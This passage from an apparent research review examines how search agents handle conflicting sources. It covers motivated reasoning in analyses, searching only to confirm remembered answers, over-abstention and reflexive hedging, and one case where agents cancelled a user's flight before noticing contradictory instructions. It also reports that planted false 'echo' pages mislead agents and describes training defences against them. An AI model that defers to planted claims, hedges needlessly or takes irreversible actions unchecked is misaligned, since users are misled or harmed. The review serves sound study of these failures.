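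If the agents believed that vaccines and alcohol call for different adjustments, the difference between the labels should have been the same in both versions of the data. For GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash it reversed, which Yang calls "suggestive" evidence of motivated reasoning. The difference would also reverse if the agents took an implausible result as a sign of a faulty analysis. Their doubts about the vaccine were reasonable outside the synthetic data. But the user had asked what the data showed, and adjusting for events after the exposure is a mistake whichever way it moves the result.

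Clearer instructions reduced the problem for GLM-5.2. When the exposure was harmful, the model reported harm in every alcohol run but in only 12% of the vaccine runs. The vaccine figure rose to 28% when the prompt specified that the aim was to find the total causal effect, and to 46% when the materials also made clear which measurements came after the exposure. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the flawed adjustment. Its records show that it often applied a fixed rule for the analysis, whether or not the results fitted its beliefs.

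### Searching to confirm a remembered answer

Agents that search the web may also start with an answer in mind. In the test mentioned earlier from *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from BrowseComp-Plus and an index without the documents that supported the answers. A question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct. Six models solved an average of 26.1% of the questions without tools and 6.2% when they searched the depleted index, and all six did worse with search.

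The researchers concluded that agents often guess an answer from memory and use search mainly to confirm it. In a related analysis, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a search result. When agents retrieved a document supporting the correct answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The drop in accuracy has other possible causes. The index still contained documents that looked relevant but did not help, and these may have misled agents. Models without tools also had to make their best guess when uncertain, whereas the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation, so some agents may have withheld answers they would otherwise have guessed.

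Agents could search for confirmation, as the researchers claim, without protecting a belief. An agent that scrutinized only unwelcome evidence would have kept its remembered answer when nothing supported it, but many of these agents apparently gave up correct answers.

Fan and colleagues limited the role of memory by writing 335 questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on the older BrowseComp questions. People solved about 30% of each set, so the new questions were probably not much harder to research. Many runs on the older questions ended after very few searches, but such short runs largely disappeared on the new ones. Agents that stop as soon as they confirm a remembered answer would produce this pattern, although stopping early is reasonable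 when the memory is reliable.

### An explicit search for counter-evidence

An agent's choice of query can bias its search before it sees any results. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies this in tasks where models propose a hypothesis and then choose evidence to test it. One remedy is to give the agent a separate action for seeking evidence against a claim.

*ToE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checking system tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-20b. A small neural network chooses among eight actions, such as searching Wikipedia, searching for counter-evidence or stopping, and a language model writes the query. The network's input includes the number of supporting and opposing passages found so far. During training, the network receives a reward when a search makes the verdict more reliable or changes the estimated probability that the claim is true. The reward is the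 same whether that probability rises or falls, so it doesn't favor evidence that agrees with the system's current estimate.

The team then removed groups of actions to see how much each contributed:

| Actions available | All claims correct | False claims correct | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.4 |
| No counter-evidence search | 63.3% | 50.0% | 4.0 |
| No social media | 63.3% | 83.3% | 3.8 |
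| No Wikipedia or fact-checking sites | 56.6% | 75.0% | 7.8 |

The percentages are consistent with a set of only 30 claims, 12 of them false. If so, the system reached five fewer correct verdicts without the counter-evidence search, including three fewer on false claims. Removing social media reduced correct verdicts by the same number, but with no drop on false claims, so the counter-evidence search may be particularly useful for exposing falsehoods. The system also took fewer steps without the counter-evidence search, so some of the drop could come from searching less.

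A query for counter-evidence is also one-sided and may turn up objections even to a true claim. Such queries did not visibly reduce accuracy on true claims in this small test, where the system judged 11 of the 12 correctly with the action and 10 without it.

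## When to stop with the conflict unresolved

Some conflicts remain after the agent has made every search worth making. For example, five of the travel blogs may disagree with the other four, and the museum may have posted no notice. The agent then has to stop searching without knowing which side is right.

### Four endings and what they are worth

The agent can choose a side, report both sides, abstain, or ask the user. Suppose a user asks what a museum charges, and the agent finds one page listing €8 and another listing €12. One page may be wrong, both may be out of date, or the lower price may be for students. The payoffs below are invented and keep the earlier scores of 1 for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

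| Ending | The likelier price is right | The other price is right | Neither is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the likelier price | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Report both prices and their sources | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A report of both prices is worth less than a correct answer because the user still has to find out which one applies. If neither price is right, the report does some harm because the user will expect to pay one of them.

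Asking the user a question lowers the agent's score by 0.2. If the user can resolve the conflict, the agent answers correctly, for a final score of 0.8. Otherwise, it uses the best of the other endings.

Let $p$ be the probability that the likelier price is right, $s$ the probability that either listed price is right, and $u$ the probability that the user can settle the matter. The expected scores are

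$$\text{choose} = 3p - 2, \qquad \text{report} = 0.9s - 0.5, \qquad \text{abstain} = 0$$

$$\text{ask} = -0.2 + u + (1-u)M$$

where $M$ is the highest of the first three. Each ending is best in one of these situations:

| Situation | $p$ | $s$ | $u$ | Choose | Report | Abstain | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page is much more reliable | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.53 |
| The pages are about equally reliable | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.50 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.18 |
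| Both pages are old | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.10 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.10 |
| The price probably depends on the visitor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.66 |

If one of the two prices must be right, the agent should pick one rather than report both only when it is more than 80% sure. Reporting both is better than abstaining when $s$ is above about 0.56. Asking the user is worthwhile when $u(1 - M)$ exceeds 0.2. That requires a 29% chance that the user can help in the second situation and a 67% chance in the first, where the agent can already expect a good score without asking.

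These thresholds depend on the stakes. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 10 instead of 2, an agent that was 90% sure should report both prices, because choosing one would have an expected score of −0.1. Xie and colleagues similarly say that stopping early suits casual conversation, while medical diagnosis can justify a longer search and legal research requires exhaustive coverage.

Another search has to improve on the best ending already available. Suppose that in the second situation, a search has a 20% chance of finding the official price list and otherwise changes nothing. It would raise the expected score by $0.2 \times (1 - 0.31) \approx 0.14$. If the agent could only choose or abstain, the same search would raise it by 0.2. An agent that can report a conflict can therefore reasonably stop somewhat earlier.

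Unlu (2026) notes in *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* that researchers have mostly studied clarification, abstention and when to stop searching separately. Most of the experiments below therefore cover only one or two of these.

### How further searching can do harm

Xie and colleagues also tested how searching affects abstention. They assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones ask about things nobody knows yet ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). They paired these with answerable questions of similar length and content so that models could not recognize the unanswerable ones by style.

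Nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, answered the questions without tools and then with up to ten searches of Wikipedia. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of this fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped by more than 30 points. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, did not get worse. For most of these models, the harm was small compared with the gain on answerable questions.

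"Abstention" here includes answers with essential caveats and requests for clarification, so the experiment does not show whether the models chose the best way to abstain.

Xie and colleagues measure cost in tokens per correctness (TPC), adding up the totals over all questions:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\text{tokens written} + 0.25 \times \text{tokens read} + 500 \times \text{searches}}{\text{correct responses}}$$

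In TPC, an appropriate abstention counts as a correct response, and the weights reflect typical prices for models and search services. Average TPC doubled with search, from 382 to 765. OpenAI's research agent o4-mini-deep-research had a TPC of about 38,900.

The searches raised accuracy on answerable questions by 13 points, so a higher TPC does not prove that they were wasteful. TPC also counts a wrong answer and a needless abstention as equally bad. A user who would lose money by acting on a wrong answer needs a measure that separates the two.

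The content of the search results made a large difference. For the unanswerable questions, a language model sorted the retrieved documents into positive ones, which misleadingly seemed to support an answer, and negative ones, which indicated that the question had no answer, for example through statements of uncertainty or contradictions. The table gives the range over six models:

| Documents retrieved | Rate of abstention |
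|---|---|
| Only positive | 16–20% |
| At least as many positive as negative | 36–57% |
| More negative than positive | 72–84% |
| Only negative | 89–99% |

Some of this difference may come from the questions, because a question that leads to plainly negative pages may be easier to recognize as unanswerable. Negative documents also made up only 13 to 22% of those retrieved, as people seldom write pages about what nobody knows. When the team added ten artificial negative documents per question to the collection, abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The search engine may have ranked the new documents too low for them to reach the models.

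An agent that keeps searching can also lose a correct answer it already had. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) reports a test of Search-R1 on 200 questions that checked what the agent would have answered at each stage. On 60 questions, the agent had the right answer early and did not need the extra searches. On another 10, it had the right answer earlier but ended with a wrong one. Stopping at the best point for each question would have raised accuracy from 46.5% to 51.5%. A lower search limit for every question would not achieve this, since accuracy was 43.0% with two searches and 47.0% with four. *SAAS* (2026) traces such extra searches to training with outcome rewards.

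An agent cannot know which of its answers are right, but it can use other signals to decide when to stop. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) found that most rounds of a deep research run add little or nothing. They built a controller that tracks how new the results are and how much of the topic they cover. On average, it saved 14 searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus and improved accuracy by 3%.

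### When only the user knows

In the museum example, asking the user was best when the price depended on the visitor. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of case with DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mainly in Chinese. The questions contain 463 points where the user's description fits several things or nothing.

One question mentions an award-winning game by Pathea Games, and two of the studio's games fit that description. The agent then has to identify the publisher of an earlier game in the series and follow several more links. If it picks the wrong game, it can still find a publisher and continue, with no sign that anything is wrong. If it asks the simulated user (played by Gemini 3 Flash), the user recalls which award the game won.

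Nine models all reached the same 146 ambiguous points. Their average success depended on what they did there:

| Behavior | Success |
|---|---|
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |

Tao and colleagues suggest that agents that search repeatedly have often noticed several candidates but fail to ask a question to resolve their uncertainty. This would be another case of a judgment that does not lead to the right action. But the agents chose their own behavior and may have searched more at the harder points, so the 4.6-point difference between the two kinds of guessing does not show that searching caused the failures. The difference was also slightly reversed for MiniMax-M2.7.

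Asking had a large advantage for every model, partly because of the benchmark's design. The benchmark includes only ambiguities that a single clue can resolve, and the simulated user always has that clue, so $u$ in the payoff table is close to 1. It would be lower for a real user who has forgotten which award the game won.

Even so, the agents often failed to ask. Hunyuan 3.0 Preview searched and then asked at 23% of points, the lowest share, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so at 55%, the highest. A prompt that warned of possible ambiguity made ten models much better at detecting it but raised their average accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

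Agents noticed false descriptions more easily than descriptions with several matches. For example, one question refers to a country by a made-up nickname, which no search will find. When a description matches two games, the agent may find the first and miss the second.

### Tasks that cannot succeed

The choice of ending matters more when the agent takes an action it cannot undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent can go ahead with one task in each pair, while the other has a single change that should make it refuse or ask. In one pair, a user wants a briefing based on a file that should be the approved 2024 draft of a law. In the changed version, the file's own data give the year as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the first task and refuses or asks on the second. Always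 refusing therefore scores 0%, and choosing at random scores at most 25%.

Conflicting evidence was the hardest of eight reasons for holding back. The 17 models passed an average of 28% of the conflicting-evidence pairs, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 40%. The models usually failed by going ahead when they should have held back. With only 30 to 39 pairs per category and one run per task, small differences between models mean little.

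In the three categories where problems appear only during the task, including conflicting evidence, 74% of the models' failures to hold back came after a tool had returned information that revealed the problem. Other agents acted before checking. Seven models canceled a user's flight and only then reported that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which was too late to help the traveler much.

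In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing tools that every successful run had used. They told nine models to judge, before starting, whether each task was feasible. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate, wrongly going ahead on 23.5% of the tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest, at 73.9%. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average error rate from 54.6% to 17.5%.

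The two models that wrongly continued least often, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, also completed the fewest of the original tasks, which were possible, so part of their advantage may be that they stop more readily in general. The test also covers only judgments made in advance, whereas a search agent usually discovers a conflict partway through. *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) is closer to that situation. According to Liu and colleagues, it includes tasks that turn out to be impossible, for instance because a shop does not have the item, and measures how quickly agents stop.

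### Whether reporting a conflict is an easy way out

An agent that reported a conflict on every question would hardly ever be wrong, but it would score lower when one page is much more reliable. In that case, the payoff table gives a report 0.40 and a direct answer 0.70. Reporting both sides can also mislead the user by presenting a planted or copied claim as a serious alternative.

The objection is strong against any test that uses only questions with conflicts, because an agent that always hedges would get a perfect score. Encouraging agents to hold back can also make them less useful. For example, instructions to report conflicts lowered accuracy on MoNaCo. When Xie and colleagues told six models that abstaining was acceptable, average abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. That is a good trade on average,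 but Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.5 points of accuracy. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer relative to an abstention, which a training reward can also set.

Matched questions without a conflict can expose a reflexive hedge. The useful figure is the difference

$$R = P(\text{report} \mid \text{conflict}) - P(\text{report} \mid \text{matched question, no conflict})$$

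An agent that reports a conflict on 90% of the conflict questions and 85% of the matched ones has an $R$ of 0.05. An agent with rates of 60% and 5% has an $R$ of 0.55. The second agent misses more conflicts, but its reports are much stronger evidence of a conflict.

A high $R$ is not enough, because an agent can report a real conflict that it could easily have settled. Testing for this takes a third version of the question:

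| Version of the museum question | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The two pages agree | Answer |
| The pages disagree, and the museum's website lists the price | Open the website, then answer |
| The pages disagree, and the website lists no price | Check the website, then report both prices |

An agent that always hedges fails the first two versions, and one that always picks a side without checking fails the third. An agent that immediately reports every disagreement gives the right kind of answer in the first and third but fails the second. The pairs in *AgentAbstain* correspond roughly to the first and third versions, so they would not detect this failure.

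The trajectory shows whether the agent tried the museum's website before it reported the conflict. If the agent did not, its report may still be accurate, but the user is left to make a check that the agent could have made.

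## Training agents to verify when sources disagree

Training could make agents more likely to check a conflict before reporting it, but the usual reward gives them almost no reason to.

### What an outcome reward teaches about stopping

An agent gets the same outcome reward for a correct answer whether it answered quickly or checked carefully first. When the collection of pages contains no planted false claims, training therefore rewards the agent for answering from the first passage that states an answer. Searching again adds no reward and makes the agent more likely to reach the search limit without answering.

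The same reward also gives an agent no reason to abstain. Abstaining earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, while an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p$, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than abstaining.

Outcome rewards do not necessarily make agents search less overall. In *EchoSpec* (November 2026), Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1's exact-match reward. In one test on unaltered Wikipedia, the trained model made 2.51 searches per question, up from 1.22 before training. The questions required several facts, so an agent that searched only once often had no answer. The model learned to search until it had an answer, but not to check it.

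### Eight copies of a false claim

Yang and colleagues then measured what happens when echoes displace the evidence from search results. They took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, each with a known Wikipedia passage (the "primary evidence") that states the answer. Another model wrote the echoes, short pages that asserted a wrong answer without support. The researchers added one, three or eight of these pages to an index of 21 million passages and left the primary evidence in place. Agents saw three passages per search and could search up to four times.

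With eight echoes, agents got 58 to 73% of the questions wrong that they had answered correctly without them. This range covers five untrained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and seven released agents trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models did no better, and Qwen2.5-32B switched to the false answer on 63% of the questions.

The echoes also reduced Search-R1's average number of searches per question, from 2.49 on the clean collection to about 1.9 with eight echoes. The drop was almost the same when the echoes asserted the correct answer, a control that *DRNOISE* lacked. This result suggests that agents stop early because they have found an answer, whether or not it conflicts with anything else in the collection.

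The agents often never saw the conflict. Yang and colleagues examined three agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, using only questions that each agent had answered correctly on the clean collection. The agents retrieved the primary evidence in 53 to 72% of runs with one echo, but in only 20 to 31% with eight. They gave the false answer in 70 to 85% of the runs where they missed this evidence and in 25 to 34% of those where they found it. Questions with easily found evidence may be easier in other ways too, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much finding the evidence helps.

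Untrained models were already vulnerable to echoes, so reinforcement learning did not create the problem. It affected abstention much more. When the researchers deleted the primary evidence, untrained Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about half the questions. After exact-match training, it abstained on fewer than 15% in each of three runs. But much of the lost abstention had little to do with missing evidence, because all the models tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available.

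### Five ways to change the collection

To give agents a reason to check, Yang and colleagues altered the pages behind each training question and set the correct response to match:

| Change | What happens to the pages | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Paraphrases of the primary evidence are added | The original answer |
| Inject | Echoes of a false claim are added | The original answer |
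| Consistent | Echoes of the correct answer are added | The original answer |
| Rewrite | The primary evidence now states a different answer | The new answer |
| Delete | The primary evidence and related passages with the answer are hidden | Abstain |

True and false echoes are worded identically except for the answer, so an agent cannot learn to tell them apart by style or number and has to look for the primary evidence.

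The design assumes that the primary evidence is always right. In the rewritten version, the agent should give the new answer even if it remembers the real one. This can teach an agent to prefer an encyclopedia article to an unsupported assertion, but not how to choose between two primary sources that disagree.

### Demonstrations of a longer search

Untrained models rarely searched past the echoes, so the researchers began training with demonstrations, a stage they call a warm-start. They gave Qwen2.5-32B a note listing the articles that led to the answer and told it to reach them by following names in the question.

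They kept a trajectory only if the model retrieved the primary evidence and answered correctly, or abstained after at least three searches when the evidence was missing. They rejected trajectories that mentioned the note, as well as any that searched for an article title before it had appeared in the question or an earlier passage, since those searches had relied on the note. They then removed the note from the remaining 3,582 trajectories and trained smaller models to imitate them.

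One test question asks when the person who employed William Flannery as an architect entered publishing. Eight echoes gave the year as 1890. Search-R1 searched for Flannery, read the echoes and answered 1890. The agent trained with EchoSpec made a similar first search, which also returned an article identifying Flannery's employer as William Randolph Hearst. It then searched for Hearst's biography and his start in publishing, and found the article that gives the correct year, 1887.

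### A penalty for wrong answers

The second stage used GRPO on the altered collections, with a reward that distinguishes wrong answers from abstentions:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{correct answer with the primary evidence, or correct abstention} \\ \alpha & \text{correct answer without the primary evidence} \\ 0 & \text{abstention when the evidence is available} \\ -\lambda & \text{any other outcome} \end{cases}$$

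Suppose the agent has retrieved the primary evidence and its answer has probability $p$ of being right. Answering has an expected reward of $p - \lambda(1-p)$, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, which gives a threshold of about 9%, so the penalty discourages only very weak guesses. The penalty of 2 in the earlier museum example would give a threshold of 67%.

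Without the primary evidence, a correct answer earns only $\alpha = 0.25$, and the threshold rises to $\lambda/(\alpha+\lambda)$, or about 29%. This formula assumes that the collection contains the evidence, but an agent that has not found any cannot be sure of that. If the agent thinks the evidence is missing with probability $d$, abstaining has an expected reward of $d$. Answering has an expected reward of only $0.25(1-d) - 0.1d$, even if the agent is certain what the answer would be if the evidence exists. Abstaining is therefore better once $d$ exceeds about 19%, so the deleted-evidence questions give the agent another reason to abstain, besides $\lambda$.

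Standard GRPO would make the size of $\lambda$ irrelevant in some groups. Suppose six attempts at a question include two abstentions and four wrong answers. The mean reward is $-2\lambda/3$ and the standard deviation is about $0.47\lambda$. Dividing by the standard deviation gives each abstention an advantage of 1.41 and each wrong answer −0.71, whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 10. In general, if $k$ of $G$ attempts abstain and the rest are wrong, the advantages are

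$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

A small penalty can therefore push the model toward abstention as strongly as a large one. With $\lambda = 0.1$, standard GRPO raised abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 training steps. Yang and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, the advantages become 0.067 and −0.033, and they grow in proportion to $\lambda$.

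The final part of the reward is an acquisition bonus, which gives the agent 0.3 for retrieving the primary evidence and up to 0.15 for retrieving the articles leading to it. Since the bonus is the same whether the agent then answers or abstains, it encourages searching without changing the threshold for answering. But it can be generous, since an agent that retrieves everything and then gives a wrong answer still earns 0.35 in total.

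### What improved and what did not

This table compares agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. The columns for evidence reached and correct answers refer to tests with eight false echoes:

| Agent | Deference, one echo | Deference, eight echoes | Evidence reached | Correct | Abstained when evidence was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Search-R1 | 46.0% | 69.1% | 13.3% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
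| Exact-match reward, same questions | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| EchoSpec without demonstrations | 45.4% | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
| EchoSpec demonstrations only | 20.8% | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| Full EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

The full method also made Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B defer less to eight echoes, lowering their rates of deference to 30.4% and 30.6%, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B reached the evidence in 26.5% of runs. The trained Qwen2.5-7B did about as well with two search systems it had not used in training.

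Even so, with eight echoes, it missed the primary evidence in about three quarters of runs and answered 16.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.3% on the clean collection. Much of the drop in deference therefore did not lead to correct answers.

The training also reduced accuracy when the echoes were true. On one of the two test sets, Search-R1 answered 62.5% of the questions correctly with eight true echoes, compared with 44.2% for the EchoSpec agent. Across seven standard sets of questions without added echoes, the EchoSpec agent answered 34.9% of all questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1. However, the EchoSpec agent abstained more often, and 47.1% of the answers it gave were right.

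Abstention was still poorly matched to whether the evidence was available. The trained Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and 27.8% when it was available, a difference of only about 10 points. Llama-3.1-8B distinguished the two cases better, with rates of 52.5% and 25.0%.

The agent's resistance to echoes also depended partly on which model wrote them. It deferred to eight echoes 19.0% of the time when they came from the model that wrote the training echoes, but 38.8% of the time when they came from another model. Most of the gap appeared in runs where the agent missed the evidence. In those runs, it abstained twice as often when the echoes came from the familiar model. Real web pages vary far more than the output of two models.

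TrustRAG, a simple filter that discards clusters of suspiciously similar passages, was competitive only on deference. It reduced the untrained model's deference to 22.8%, but the model answered only 9.4% of the questions correctly. Adding the filter to the EchoSpec agent reduced deference to 12.8% and raised correct answers to 19.0%. Filtering and training can therefore complement each other, because the agent still has to write the next query after a filter removes echoes.

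### Why more searches were not enough

EchoSpec combines several changes, so the researchers removed them one at a time. The demonstrations and the reinforcement learning both mattered, as the table shows. Removing the wrong-answer penalty, the lower reward for answers without evidence, or the acquisition bonus left deference between 29 and 31%, compared with 32.4% for the full method in the matching run. Each test used one training run, so these differences could easily be noise. Removing the wrong-answer penalty did reduce abstention, from 39.6 to 20.6%.

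Much of the method's success came from the quality of the demonstrations, which a larger model produced. When the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced its own demonstrations with the help of the note, deference after both stages was 51.5%.

With eight echoes, letting Search-R1 make up to eight searches hardly changed its behavior. It stopped after about two and deferred 66.2% of the time. A harness can enforce a minimum number of searches without any training, much as the enforced rule in the broken-tool experiment made the agent stop. When forced to search at least three times, Search-R1 averaged 3.18 searches and reached the evidence in 29.5% of runs, more often than the EchoSpec agent, but it still deferred 55.5% of the time.

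The queries help explain why. One question asks who wrote the song sung by the performer of *The Story*, and the echoes named Tim Hanseroth. Search-R1 used "Tim Hanseroth" as its second query, found that he was a songwriter for the performer, Brandi Carlile, and took this as confirmation. The EchoSpec agent identified Carlile first, then looked up the song and found the correct writer, Phil Hanseroth.

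The EchoSpec agent searched only slightly more when sources conflicted, averaging 2.81 searches with eight false echoes and 2.71 on the clean collection. It also reached the primary evidence slightly more often when the echoes were true (31.3%) than when they were false (25.8%). The agent seems to check unsupported claims in general, which makes sense because it cannot know whether an echo is false until it has found the evidence.

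Training also improved how the agent used the evidence it found. In runs that retrieved the primary evidence despite eight echoes, the trained agent gave the false answer 5.6% of the time on one test set and 13.0% on the other, compared with 30.8% for the untrained model. The trained agent responded better to a visible conflict, but the improvement was in its answers rather than in the number of searches.

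### Reinforcement learning needs successes to reinforce

Without demonstrations, EchoSpec's reinforcement learning did not reduce deference. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They built a text game in which the right response to conflicting evidence is known exactly.

The player has to open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. Normally, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In 5% of cases, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt produces the same message, "nothing", in both cases. After $k$ failures of the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

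$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

The probability $\pi$ that the hammer works is 21% after the key fails once, 57% after two failures and 87% after three. If only one attempt remains, the key works with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so switching to the hammer is better when $\pi$ exceeds about 0.44. An ideal player would therefore try the key twice before using the hammer.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games in which a simulated player followed the formula but switched to the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$ instead of always choosing the better tool. The models learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. After reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, these figures changed to 10% and 77%. The reward made the models more decisive both after one failure and after two, so it did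 not simply strengthen their preference for the familiar key.

Agents failed to learn to switch from the key to the hammer when the training games too rarely showed a timely switch. When the hammer appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch, but none of 90 runs did when it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer. The key still won most games, so reinforcement learning made the hammer even rarer, cutting its remaining probability by between a quarter and a half.

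Most runs learned either everything or nothing. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch on all nine tested pairs of obstacles and tools, 138 learned to switch on none, and only 19 fell in between. The researchers could predict the odds from the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch:

$$D = \sum_i r\left(1 - (1-q_i)^N\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the untrained model's chance of winning problem $i$ by switching in a single attempt, $N$ is the number of attempts in a group, and $r$ is the number of times each problem appears. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

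The number of groups matters because a second success within a group adds little. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch using groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did using groups of 256. Repeating the same 400 problems eight times raised the result for groups of 256 to 10 of 10. Runs could also learn a rare behavior with more training. At the 1-in-232 level, where no run had succeeded, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch with four or eight times as much training.

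### What this suggests about demonstrations

A warm start on demonstrations can raise $q_i$ before reinforcement learning begins. EchoSpec uses six attempts per group. If searching past the echoes succeeds in 1 of 1,000 attempts, about 0.6% of groups will contain a success, and it would take roughly 5,800 groups to expect 35 that do. If demonstrations raise the rate to 1 in 10, about 75 groups are enough. EchoSpec's training included 2,400 groups on altered collections, 40% of them with false echoes, so such an increase could determine whether the agent learns to search past the echoes.

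The number 35 should not be applied directly to search agents. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B answered 5.5% of the questions correctly with eight false echoes. If its chances were equal on every question, nearly 280 of the training groups with false echoes would have contained a correct answer, yet reinforcement learning alone did not reduce deference. Either a search agent needs many more successes, or few of these correct answers came from searching further after finding the echoes. The second explanation is plausible because the untrained model averaged only 1.1 searches with eight echoes in two other tests. Counting only successes that followed a second search would give a better estimate before training.

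The game also differs from web search. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and the game's language had 108 tokens. The conflict came from the player's own failed actions, not from two documents. Every obstacle followed the same pattern, which may explain the all-or-nothing results. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also examined OLMo-3-7B, a normal pre-trained model, but they could not test reinforcement learning on it because its final version won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly due to invalid replies.

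The experiments support only the more limited conclusion that an agent cannot learn from a reward to resolve conflicts if it hardly ever resolves one during training. Remedies include demonstrations, more attempts, and repeated problems.

### Pairs that teach when to stop

EchoSpec's demonstrations teach where to search as well as when to stop, while *CaRT* teaches only when to stop. Liu and colleagues looked for points in simulated medical conversations where one more question and answer sharply increased the chance of a correct diagnosis. They labeled the conversation up to that point, including the new question and answer, "terminate". They then replaced only that last question and answer with less useful ones, so that the chance of a correct diagnosis fell below 30%, and labeled this version "continue". GPT-4o added an explanation for each label, and they trained Qwen2.5-3B on the pairs.

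The two conversations in each pair have the same number of questions, so the model cannot use length to distinguish them. A model fine-tuned on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as conversations grew longer, regardless of their content. In three example conversations, a model trained on the pairs instead became more likely to stop when the decisive information arrived.

The full method diagnosed more patients correctly than a rule that stopped every conversation after the same average number of questions. Its advantage was smaller on skin diseases, which were absent from the training data. Adding reinforcement learning made the conversations longer.

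CaRT taught the model to recognize missing information, a different skill from responding to conflict. Researchers could adapt the method by pairing two search histories of equal length that differ only in whether the last page agrees with an earlier one. The label for whether to keep searching would have to depend on whether another search could settle the disagreement. Otherwise, the agent would learn to continue after every contradiction, including those that no source can resolve.

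### Rewards for using sources properly

An agent can retrieve good evidence and then ignore it and rely on its own memory. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to make this visible in *SOAR*. For each query, the agent receives retrieved passages and a list of facts that the same model recalls without seeing the rest of the run. Before answering, the agent must declare whether it is relying on "internal" or "external" information. It earns a small bonus if its answer matches the declared source, on top of the main reward for a correct answer.

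With Qwen2.5-3B, GPT-5.6 Sol judged that the reasoning was not based on the supplied information in 4.05% of cases, down from 16.08% for Search-R1. The rate was 6.75% without the bonus, so separating the two sources accounted for most of the improvement. Average accuracy on seven test sets rose from 37.2% to 41.4%, and the agent's searches increased during training to about 1.6 per question.

SOAR therefore taught agents to search more and use sources more faithfully. It is less clear whether it taught them to resolve conflicts. An agent that copies an answer from a false page still gets the bonus for matching its source, though it misses the larger reward for being correct. When Huang and colleagues replaced the correct evidence with misleading text in 5% of the training questions, the 7-billion-parameter agent's average accuracy fell by 1.9 points, compared with 3.9 for Search-R1. This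 experiment measured how bad training data affected later performance on ordinary questions, so it does not show whether an agent searches more when it finds conflicting evidence.

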